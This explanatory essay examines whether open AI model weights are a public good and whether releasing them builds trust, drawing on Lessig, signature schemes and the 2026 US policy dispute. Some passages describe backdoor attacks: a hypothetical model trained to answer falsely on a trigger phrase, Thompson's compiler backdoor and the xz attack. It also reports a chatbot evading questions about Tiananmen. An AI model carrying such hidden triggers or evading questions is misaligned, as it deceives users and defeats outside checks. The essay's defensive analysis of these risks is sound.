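# Are open model weights a public good, and can they establish trust in a model?

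## What released weights are, and what it would mean to trust them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download and run it. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight language models. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, more than half of the large general-purpose models offered commercially in 2025 were open-weight.

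Supporters of open-weight releases claim that published weights are a global public good. They also claim that publishing weights gives people a reason to trust a model, because nobody has to take the developer's word for what it is. Evaluating either claim requires knowing what a developer releases and what "public good" and "trust" mean, since people use both terms in several senses at once.

### From training data to a file

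A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for every word fragment that could come next. Software turns the text into numbers and sends them through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The layout of the layers is the model's architecture. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the output is meaningless.

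The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers get from there to a useful model. They collect text and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want. They then pre-train the model on what remains. Suppose a passage reads "The capital of France is Paris", and after the first five words the model gives "Paris" a probability of 2 per cent. For every weight, the training program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have raised that probability, and nudges the weight in that direction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

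Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, more selective datasets. They may give it examples from one field, such as radiology, or reward the answers that human raters prefer. Distillation is a cheap variant in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Each of these steps changes the values of the same set of weights. The training data shapes the weights, but they contain no catalogue of that data, although the OECD notes that a model may memorise particular passages.

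Running the finished model to get answers is inference. It leaves the weights as they are, but it takes chips and electricity every time.

Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 27 July 2026, is an example of what people download when a developer releases a model's weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a blog post from the same day, put the size at 1.56 terabytes. A copy on Hugging Face, the website where developers usually publish open models, consists of 118 files. The weights fill 96 of them and consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, stored at a little over half a byte each. The other 22 files are much smaller. They include a configuration file that describes the architecture, short programs that convert text and pictures into the model's input format, a licence, and a model card, the developer's own description of the model and its test scores. Moonshot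 AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants its permission free of charge.

The training data is missing. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 on its own site, publishes a form with entries for the training data's size, collection and labelling, all marked "Undisclosed" (NVIDIA, 2026).

The files also do not run by themselves. Before the release, Northflank, a cloud company, listed what people were waiting for in order to run Kimi K3 on their own machines: the weights, the licence, the tokenizer (which splits text into fragments), Moonshot's deployment guidance and a compatible version of vLLM, a program that loads a model onto chips and handles users' requests. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced that version on the day of the release. People also need hardware that can run the model, which NVIDIA tested on eight of its GB300 chips, made for data centres.

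### Levels of openness

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to a model, from none to complete publication. Three of them matter most to the argument about trust.

| Level | What outsiders get | What they can do with it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through a service | A chat window, or a connection for their own programs | Send inputs and read outputs | Claude 4, Midjourney v7 |
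| Open weights | The weights, the architecture and code to run them | Run, copy, examine and fine-tune the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Fully open | Training data, training code and documentation as well | Study how the data shaped the model and, with enough chips, repeat the training | OLMo, Pythia |

Outsiders can find out more about a model from open weights than through a service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the difference. A company that offers only a service can change the model at any time without announcing it. On a test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. The company may also add hidden instructions to the user's question, filter the answer or let the system search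 the web, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given result. With downloaded weights, a researcher can keep one version permanently, run it without those additions, and read the probabilities and intermediate numbers it computes as well as its text.

Open weights can be released without the training data. If test questions appeared in that data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability, and a researcher may have no way to know. Michaelov and colleagues therefore count open weights as sufficient for evaluating and comparing models, but only sometimes for explaining why a model behaves as it does. A person who uses Kimi K3 through a hosting company has only service access, even though the weights are public.

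Many people call open-weight models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object that the term overstates what outsiders get, because in science and software it implies enough disclosure for others to reproduce and improve the work. The Open Source Initiative's definition for AI keeps that standard. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, reject a single scale of openness and propose a matrix, because data, model files, source code and documentation can each be open to a different degree. The three levels above are therefore a simplification, since a developer may publish excellent documentation and no data, or good data under a restrictive licence.

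### The two tests of a public good

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep people from using the good, usually until they pay. These two properties are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Someone can keep others out | Nobody can keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | A loaf of bread in a shop | Fish in the open sea |
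| **One person's use leaves no less for others** | A film in a half-empty cinema | The light of a street lamp |

Only the street lamp is a public good. Bread is a private good, the fish are a common resource, and the film is a club good. A global public good is one that benefits people across countries. The standard example is the eradication of smallpox. Nobody's safety from the disease reduces anyone else's, and no government could withhold it from a particular family.

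The category matters because markets tend to produce too few public goods. A supplier who cannot exclude people who don't pay will struggle to earn back the cost, so governments or donors often pay instead.

In ordinary speech, "a public good" often just means something good for the public. School meals fit that description, but they aren't a public good in the economic sense, because a meal eaten by one child can't feed another. A nerve agent recipe posted all over the internet is a public good in the economic sense, because anyone can use it and one person's use leaves it available to others, but nobody would call it good for the public. So evidence that open models help small companies, or that they help criminals, is relevant to whether they are good for the public but not to whether they are a public good in the economic sense.

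The tests should also be applied separately to the file of weights, an hour on the chips that run it, and the next version, which the developer has yet to train and pay for, because the results may differ. Legal exclusion also differs from practical exclusion, since a licence can forbid a use that nobody can prevent. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A hosting site can take a model down, but, as Bengio and colleagues stress, nobody can recall the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

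### Five questions about trust

Somebody who says "I trust this model" may mean any of several things. Google (2023) proposed that users of a free model ask who published it, what data went into it and whether someone could have replaced it with a tampered version. A slightly longer list covers most of what people argue about:

1. Is this file the one the developer published?
2. Which earlier models did the developer build it from?
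3. What did the developer train it on?
4. How will it behave on inputs nobody has tested?
5. Are the developer's statements about it true?

The question about the file is practical. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone uploaded a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to Hugging Face that year, under a name that imitated the real one. The model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word, but the package also contained a small program that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. Hugging Face has since disabled access to the package.

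A model's ancestry and training data overlap when it is distilled from another model, because that model generated part of its training data, even if the two share no weights. Untested behaviour includes ordinary mistakes and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

The question about the developer's statements is separate from whether the model is honest. A model is honest if its answers match what it has learned and any concealment is disclosed to users. A developer can be candid about a model that misleads people on some subject, or lie about where it got an honest one.

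### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and with a good function nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same string. With the widely used function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Altering one number among 2.8 trillion would change the string just as much.

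Suppose a company, Alder, publishes a model and posts the file's hash on its own website. The model card says that Alder trained the model from scratch on licensed books. In fact, Alder took another firm's model, fine-tuned it on pirated books, and trained it to give false answers whenever a certain phrase appears. A user downloads the file from a hosting site, computes its hash, and gets a match. The match shows that this is Alder's file and that nobody swapped it on the way. But Alder computed the hash from the finished weights, so the user would also get a match if the model card were true. The match is therefore no evidence about the model's ancestry, its training data, its response to the phrase, or the truth of the card.

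Even the question about the file depends on where the hash comes from. If the hash is on the same page as the download, someone who can replace one can replace the other. Digital signatures address this by having the developer sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to verify that the holder of the secret key signed it. For models with many files, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a signed list with a hash for each file, which users can check against hashes they compute themselves. IBM signs models this way, and its instructions tell users to confirm that the signer's address is Granite.Preview@ibm.com. Under the scheme in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, each signature is also recorded in a log, so that a rogue employee cannot quietly release a model under the company's name.

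A signature does not reveal changes made before signing, so an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and the altered file would still carry a valid signature. Google (2025) therefore recommends signing during training and verifying at every later step.

Developers can sign more than hashes. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, and that it has a certain property, such as a test score. These seem to address the questions about ancestry, data and behaviour. But each claim comes with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the claim and that nobody has edited it since, but not that A told the truth. The Coalition warns that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells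 producers to test their models as well.

### Checking, and relying on the maker

All five questions involve a choice between two grounds for trust. A person can check a statement by computing a hash, running a test or repeating an experiment, or can rely on someone who will be held responsible if the statement is false. A shopper can weigh a bag of flour at home, but hardly anyone tests an aspirin. People take it because an identifiable manufacturer made it and a regulator can close the factory.

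Trusting a signed claim mostly means trusting whoever signed it. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, users start by deciding whether to trust the signer's identity, and they lower their trust in that signer if a claim proves false. Sigstore goes further, promising claims about a model's integrity and origin that users "can check for themselves" instead of just trusting the trainer. Users can check integrity this way, but whether they can check origin depends on who kept the record. In 2023, Google proposed training models on platforms that resist tampering and automatically sign a record of everything that went into the training. Such a record is harder to fake than a sentence on a model card, but the user then relies on whoever runs the platform. Google also acknowledged that the method still needed work for datasets and for models built on other models.

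Much checking is done on users' behalf. Sigstore lets users verify a signature themselves or leave it to the hosting site. Few readers of a test report on Kimi K3 could rerun the test, so they rely on the people who ran it. Open weights allow more people to run such tests, since a laboratory with the necessary chips needs neither a tie to Moonshot nor its permission.

Either ground can exist without the other. An anonymous uploader may publish weights that anyone can examine, but if they do harm, there is nobody to sue or boycott. A company that sells access to a secret model may be bound by contracts and consumer law even though its customers cannot inspect the model. A researcher who has stored a model's weights can keep using the same version, while users of a closed model depend on the provider to keep that version available. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the provider could let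 users choose an exact version, commit to keeping it available, and give assurances that the commitment is trustworthy, but they know of no provider that does all this.

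## Lessig's argument that open code supports an open society

In 1999 and 2000, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that an open society needs open code. This was a political argument, made about ordinary software, for letting people check a technology instead of just trusting its maker. The claim that open weights give people a reason to trust a model relies on much the same reasoning. Some of that reasoning applies to weights as well as it does to software, but an important part of it does not.

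### Popper's open society

The philosopher Karl Popper made the phrase "open society" famous with *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, written during the Second World War. Popper traced totalitarian politics to Plato, who believed philosophers could know the ideal form of a society and should therefore rule it. If someone has that knowledge, there is no reason to let anyone else object. As Tkacz explains in *From open source to open government* (2012), Popper denied that anyone has such knowledge. Since nobody can be certain in advance which course is best, a society has to be able to change course.

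Popper drew a practical test from this. Writing in *Der Spiegel* (1987), he said there are only two forms of state: those in which people can get rid of a government without bloodshed, and those in which they cannot. He warned against judging states by their names, citing the German Democratic Republic. A government that published all its regulations would still fail this test if people could not vote it out.

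### Code as a kind of law

Lessig used Popper's phrase without discussing Popper. He titled both an article (Lessig, 1999) and a keynote speech (Lessig, 2000) *Open Code and Open Societies*. He gave the speech in Tutzing, Germany, at a conference on free software as a model for society.

Lessig starts from the claim that code, meaning the instructions built into the internet's software and hardware, regulates people much as law does. In 1995, people had a good deal of anonymity on the internet because of how engineers had designed it, not because of any law. A computer needed only a numerical address to connect, and the address did not have to identify anyone. Businesses wanted to know who their customers were, and Lessig expected engineers to redesign the internet to make that possible. He wrote that "engineers in this sense are governors" because their redesign would end anonymity as surely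 as a statute could.

The keynote's sharper example is DVD encryption. Film companies encrypted DVDs and licensed the unlocking software to manufacturers of Windows and Mac machines, but not for Linux, the free operating system, so people who had bought a disc legally could not play it on a Linux computer. Programmers who wrote a program to unlock the discs committed a crime under a 1998 American statute. The film companies had used code to impose a rule that went further than copyright law, and the state then enforced it.

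Lessig argues that if code is a kind of law, closed code is secret law. Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into binary code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. A company that sells only the binary keeps its users from seeing what data the program collects or what it prevents them from doing. Programmers can check both if they have the source code. Lessig compares this openness to the requirement that a state publish its laws, so that the public "knows, so it can resist; or knows so it can change".

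Knowing the rules would be of limited use to people who needed permission to change them. Lessig therefore argues that open code has to belong to a commons, like streets or Shakespeare's plays, which anyone can use and build on without asking. His main example is Linux. In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, posted 10,000 lines of code for the core of an operating system. Other people improved it and combined it with GNU, a system that Richard Stallman's free-software movement had been building for years but that still lacked a core. They did not have to work for the same company or get anyone's approval. Stallman had also written a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it open.

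Lessig's account of the commons addresses both tests of a public good. He notes that a park can get crowded, but if he sings your song, you still have all of it. Thomas Jefferson concluded that nature prevents anyone from owning an idea exclusively. Lessig thinks Jefferson was right that one person's use of an idea leaves no less for others, but wrong that nature would keep ideas free. Encryption and copyright law can shut people out of something that is in no danger of running out, and whether they do is a choice that people have to defend.

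The 1999 article also compares open code with democracy. Anyone may propose an improvement to open code, just as anyone may stand for election. Some people still have more authority than others. Programmers gain it by writing code that works, and in the case of Linux what Lessig calls "a council of elders" decides which changes to accept. But people who dislike the decisions can take all the code and develop it differently. This is the closest open code comes to meeting Popper's test, since users cannot vote the maintainers out.

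### Why governments find open code harder to control

Lessig (1999), in *The Limits in Open Code*, applied the same reasoning to the state. A government that wants to control what people do online can order a software company to build the control into its product. This works well if the code is closed, because users cannot easily find or remove the control.

Lessig gives the example of the French government asking Netscape for a version of its web browser that would let the government decrypt traffic encrypted with the SSL protocol. Netscape had already opened the browser's source code, and reportedly answered that there was little it could do, partly because it did not control the SSL standard. Lessig argues that even if Netscape had built such a version, users could have seen the change and substituted a version without it. He compares this to the separation of powers in a constitution,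 which limits what a government can do whatever its intentions are.

Lessig heavily qualified this claim. He said a government could still regulate people who use open code if, for instance, most of them carried digital certificates that identified them online. He thought it hardly mattered whether a program like solitaire was open, and he did not want all code to be open, any more than he wanted all land to be public.

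### Who reads the code

Lessig's argument requires somebody to read the code, and most people can't. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made this point as part of a broader objection to Lessig's book *Code*. His *Demystifying Lessig* (2008) interprets Lessig as valuing transparency because it helps people choose between products. Lessig expected reviewers and competitors to examine source code for ordinary users, as they do with cars, rather than expecting users to study it themselves.

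Mayer-Schönberger thinks Lessig's argument overvalues transparency. He cites economists of the Austrian school, who hold that unequal knowledge drives innovation because firms invent things to get ahead of their rivals for a while. In their view, a rule that forced firms to disclose everything would remove that reward. He also objects that choosing between products is a poor model of democracy, which also involves taking part in decisions.

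The economic point is a reason not to force companies to publish their code, but it doesn't apply to code that people publish voluntarily. The point about participation is a stronger objection to the book than to the 1999 article, in which open code lets people who can program take part in making the rules. The reliance on intermediaries is harder to answer. Open code protects people who can't read it only if someone competent has examined it, and publishing the code lets people examine it but doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

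Nathaniel Tkacz makes the more basic complaint that "open" is a poor political ideal. People define it by what it opposes, which was fascism and communism for Popper and proprietary code for the free-software movement. The word therefore explains little about how an open society or project works. Tkacz recounts that around 1980 Stallman wanted to modify a new Xerox printer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology so that it would alert people when it jammed, as he had done with the previous one. Xerox had supplied the printer without its source code, and the programmer Stallman asked for it had signed a non-disclosure agreement. This happened in what Popper would have called an open society, and Tkacz blames the free competition that Popper counted among its features. He concludes that openness generates new kinds of closure, and that people stop looking for them once they have called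 something open.

This is a little unfair to Popper, who wanted institutions that people could correct, not a society without trade secrets. Stallman was free to start a movement against trade secrets. But Tkacz gives good practical advice, which is to look at how the particular project runs and whom it leaves out. For software, that means asking who can change the official version and whether anyone reviews what they do.

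### Thompson's compiler

Even a competent reader of source code may miss an attack, because computers run the binary compiled from that code, and the binary can contain an attack that the source doesn't show. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, demonstrated this in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

Unix programmers wrote in a language called C, and the compiler that translated C into binary code was itself written in C. To produce a new compiler, they had to run its source code through the old one. Thompson used this circle as follows:

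1. He added lines to the compiler's source code that recognised the Unix login program. When the compiler translated that program, it would insert a rule accepting a password that Thompson knew, for any account.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed those lines. So he added more, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both sets of additions during translation.
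3. He translated this source code with a clean compiler and installed the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. He deleted all the additions from the source code.

After that, the source code of the compiler and the login program was clean, so a reviewer could read every line and find nothing wrong. But anyone building a new compiler had to use the installed one, which put the additions back.

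Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He suggested that it might be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Taken literally, the moral is too strong, since almost nobody could live by it, and there is now a way to check a compiler that someone else wrote. A later doctoral dissertation, mentioned in a note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture, describes the method. The person checking translates the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the same source code again, and compares the new result with the official binary. Under the right conditions, the two match exactly if the official compiler is clean. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way to escape detection. The person checking still relies on other people's work, but no longer has to trust that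 one group is honest.

### The xz attack

The attack on xz in 2024 was less ingenious than Thompson's, but it nearly succeeded. Xz is a file compression program that many Linux systems depend on. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan started sending in small, useful changes. The following spring, other people complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow and that Collin should hand over to someone else. These people were probably invented, since their addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the official code directly. According to The Intercept (2024), a co-maintainer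 could add code without anyone's approval.

In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor to xz. Most of it was in two binary files that looked like test data. Projects like xz often include such files, and xz's developers had long documented that many of theirs had no better source code than the files themselves. The script that activated the hidden code was only in the packages Jia Tan prepared for download, not in the public repository, where developers follow each other's changes. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

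Andres Freund, a developer who says he is not a security researcher, discovered the xz backdoor when he investigated why logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using too much processor time. He measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. Freund (2024) published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on 29 March, when the compromised versions were still mostly limited to pre-release systems.

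The signatures on those versions were genuine. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, confirmed that Jia Tan had created the packages and signed them. A user who checked the signatures would have learned that the files came from one of the project's maintainers.

Openness helped both the attacker and the people who investigated the backdoor. The attacker got in through the kind of system Lessig had praised, in which people earn authority by their work, whoever they are. Openness also let Freund trace a slow login to the files responsible without asking anyone for permission, and it let others review every change that Jia Tan had made. But Freund started from the program's odd behaviour, and nobody had caught the backdoor by reading the code in the five weeks before his report.

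The case also complicates Thompson's advice to trust the people. Collin trusted Jia Tan because of a long run of good work. Such a record shows that someone can do the job, but a patient attacker can build one too. No one could hold Jia Tan responsible afterwards, because the name did not lead to an identifiable person.

### What carries over to weights

Lessig's argument applies fully to copying open weights but only partly to modifying them. Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model, but open-source software has to come in the form programmers would prefer for making changes, and an article in Lawfare on Meta's Llama 3.2 points out that weights without training data don't meet that requirement. The social side of Lessig's commons is also weaker for open weights. A good change to Linux can become part of its next version, but fine-tuning Kimi K3 only produces a separate variant. Moonshot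 AI decides what goes into the model's successor, and few others could afford to build one.

Lessig's comparison of open code with public law depends on people being able to read the code, and they largely cannot read model weights. He described binary code as looking like "gibberish" and contrasted it with source code, which programmers can read. Weights have no readable version, published or secret. The code that runs the model is readable, but it could be the same for an honest model and a deceptive one. A company with closed source code can look up the rules it contains, whereas a company that publishes weights is as unable as its users to read the model's rules in them. Researchers can detect some patterns in the weights, but they cannot yet rule out a hidden behaviour by inspection.

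The closest parallel to this in the xz case is the pair of test files, which reviewers let through because they were binary data that nobody expected to read line by line. Almost everything in an open-weight release is data of that kind. People can still learn a great deal by running the model on many inputs, but they can only infer how it works from the behavior they happen to observe.

The French example therefore applies only partly to model weights. If a government made a developer train a model to avoid some subject, the government could not recall the copies people had downloaded, and those people could try to reverse the training. But they would first have to notice the avoidance, and they could not remove and replace a separate module, as people could with Netscape's encryption.

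Lessig does not extend his argument for open code to all model weights. The Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024) quotes him as writing that whatever people can learn from weights "must be weighed against the enormous risk of misuse". In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compares some open-weight models to a bomb that anyone can have for free and that nobody may be able to defuse. He is worried about misuse, not about whether people can read the weights. But his worry starts from the same fact that frustrated the French government. The maker loses control of what people do with a release. In 1999 Lessig saw this mainly as a limit on governments that wanted to spy on people, but with a sufficiently dangerous model, it would also limit a government trying to protect them.

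### A closed society with open models

Gardels finds in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that China, a closed society, is winning users around the world with open models, while companies in the United States mostly sell access to closed ones. He takes this concern from Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. If open technology and open societies went together, the most open societies should be releasing the most open models. The pattern Gardels describes has exceptions, including Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but it is strong enough to need explaining.

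Yu (2025), in *Open source and under control*, had described the same tension in DeepSeek. She asked it three questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, two in Chinese and one in English. DeepSeek refused to answer two and evaded the third, while ChatGPT answered all three. A test this small cannot show how far the problem goes, or whether the refusals came from the weights or from a filter around them. But it does show that a company can publish its model's weights while its chatbot avoids a subject that the government wants to suppress.

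The paradox arises mostly because "open" has two meanings. In Popper's sense, a society is open if people can criticise their rulers and remove them, whereas a model is open if people can download its weights. A government that nobody can vote out may still have good reasons to let companies release weights, and China's government promotes open models abroad. An open society protects property, including a company's right to keep its weights private. Lessig never claimed otherwise, since he wanted a balance between property and the commons.

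So the release of a model's weights is not evidence that the society it comes from is open, or that its developer is free to speak. It does give users some independence from more than one government. Ng mentions that the White House temporarily cut off foreign access to Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. Nobody can cut off access for people who have already downloaded a model, whether it comes from China or anywhere else. But Ng also expects a model's answer about Tiananmen Square to depend on which nation it comes from, and downloading the weights does not tell users how that nation's values have shaped the model's other answers.

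Nor can we safely infer that a model is honest because it comes from an open society. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist whom Gardels quotes, expects language models everywhere to carry their culture's taboos, such as criticism of the Party in China and sensitive speech about race and gender in the West. He may be right about the models, but he leaves out the difference that mattered to Popper, which is that in an open society journalists can investigate a company's choice of taboos, former employees can contradict its account, and a court can order it to hand over documents. These checks don't make a closed model honest, but they let outsiders learn things about it that they could not learn from its weights.

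## The July 2026 dispute over open weights, and whether they are a public good

Downloaded weights give users some independence from governments, which is one reason governments take an interest in them. In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and American technology companies publicly argued over whether it should. During the dispute, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Economists would want to know whether he meant the weights file, running the model, or developing the next one.

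### The threat of restrictions

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) noted that three independent rankings placed Kimi K3 first, second and third among all models. Within days of the announcement, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration might ban the leading Chinese models.

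Officials had weighed several measures the year before. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. Security agencies considered an advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese models. The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. According to Axios, officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all three, but some of those officials had since left. One source expected a slower approach than a ban, with procurement rules, blacklist threats and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models.

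Later that week Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had already accused the American companies that sell closed models of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

### The industry letter of 24 July

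The companies that opposed restrictions published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It first had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and credited Microsoft with organising the letter.

The signatories gave three economic reasons for supporting open weights. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. Competition increases among developers and among companies that sell chips, hosting and applications. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories also claimed openness may be one of the most important routes to AI safety, because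 many people can look for a model's weaknesses.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases weights, it loses control of them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they thought prohibition was the wrong response. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

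Most of these reasons are about whether open weights are good for the public, and the signatories never use the economic term "public good". Many signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so a company that switches from renting a closed model to running an open one may become its customer. Microsoft rents out computing power, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, which benefit from models they don't have to train. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models, initially abstained but signed a little later.

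### Amodei's reply, and Mozilla's case for openness

Amodei did not sign. On 27 July, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Anthropic published a statement in which he wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He thought barring American businesses from using them would not address either of his main worries. The first was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do with a secret model. The second was that people might misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but he wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

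He proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

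Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition, although he said this had never been his goal. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising reporting by the New York Times, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Anthropic could have done so without ever seeking a ban on open weights, since two of Amodei's own measures would slow those rivals down. Anthropic therefore gave up less by opposing the ban than it might seem.

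The browser maker Mozilla signed the letter, and its chief technology officer gave a fuller defence in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). Krikorian argues that the most important struggle is over the software around a model, which determines what the model can access, remember and do. One developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurses' advice line on the same open model. He compares users of closed software to farmers who own their tractors but not the keys to the software in them, and he advises developers to keep a second model ready so they can leave a supplier. Mozilla has an interest here too, since it funds a company that builds open-source AI tools.

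Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. He may be right, but the companies' interests don't determine which side has the better argument. Nvidia would profit from widespread use of open models, and Anthropic from safety rules, whether or not open models are dangerous.

### What became of the restrictions and the bill

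The administration backed off, at least for a while. The Decoder reported that officials had discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, but after the outcry they turned to making American models more competitive. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's new framework for testing AI relied on companies volunteering their closed models for review. The framework explicitly left open models unrestricted after release. It did not set a policy on Chinese models, which officials were still negotiating separately.

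By September, Bessent was telling Congress that the United States needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). On 4 November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

Congress took up a milder measure. Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. According to a press release from his office, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department help American open models win users. The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as data theft, censorship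 and help with weapons, and publish the results alongside a comparison with American models. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called this a double standard because the department would promote one country's open models and publicise the dangers of another's.

The bill's last known step is the subcommittee vote. The bill still needs the full committee's approval, and progress after that is slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

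### The file

Amodei called harmless open models a public good because they "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them" and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers. Being free and useful isn't enough to make something a public good in the economic sense, since school meals can be both, but a file of weights comes much closer to meeting the economic definition than school meals do.

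One person can copy Kimi K3's weights without leaving less for anyone else. Downloading the 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and somebody has to pay for storage and bandwidth, but these costs are tiny compared with the cost of training. The weights therefore pass the first test of a public good, which is being non-rival, and they would pass it even if Moonshot had kept them secret. A closed model's weights are a club good, meaning they are non-rival but the owner can exclude people from using them, as a half-empty cinema can with a film.

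A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to exclude people from using it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that downloadable weights could make an American ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true for a person with a hard drive and suitable chips, but less so for a bank or a hospital, which would probably obey the law. Several of the measures considered in Washington were aimed at companies that host models for others. A ban on hosting would still let anyone download the weights, but many people would lose their only practical way to use them.

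The released file is therefore close to a public good, although a government can still exclude law-abiding people from using it. Amodei's condition that the model should have no dangerous capabilities matters only to whether the release benefits the public.

### An hour on the chips

To run the model at a reasonable speed, chips need to hold its weights in their own fast memory. The memory needed depends on the precision of the weights, the number of bits used to store each one. Using fewer bits saves memory but rounds each weight more coarsely. The table shows the memory needed for 2.8 trillion weights and how many of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte GB300 chips could hold them.

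| Precision | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | Chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 | 5.6 terabytes | 20 |
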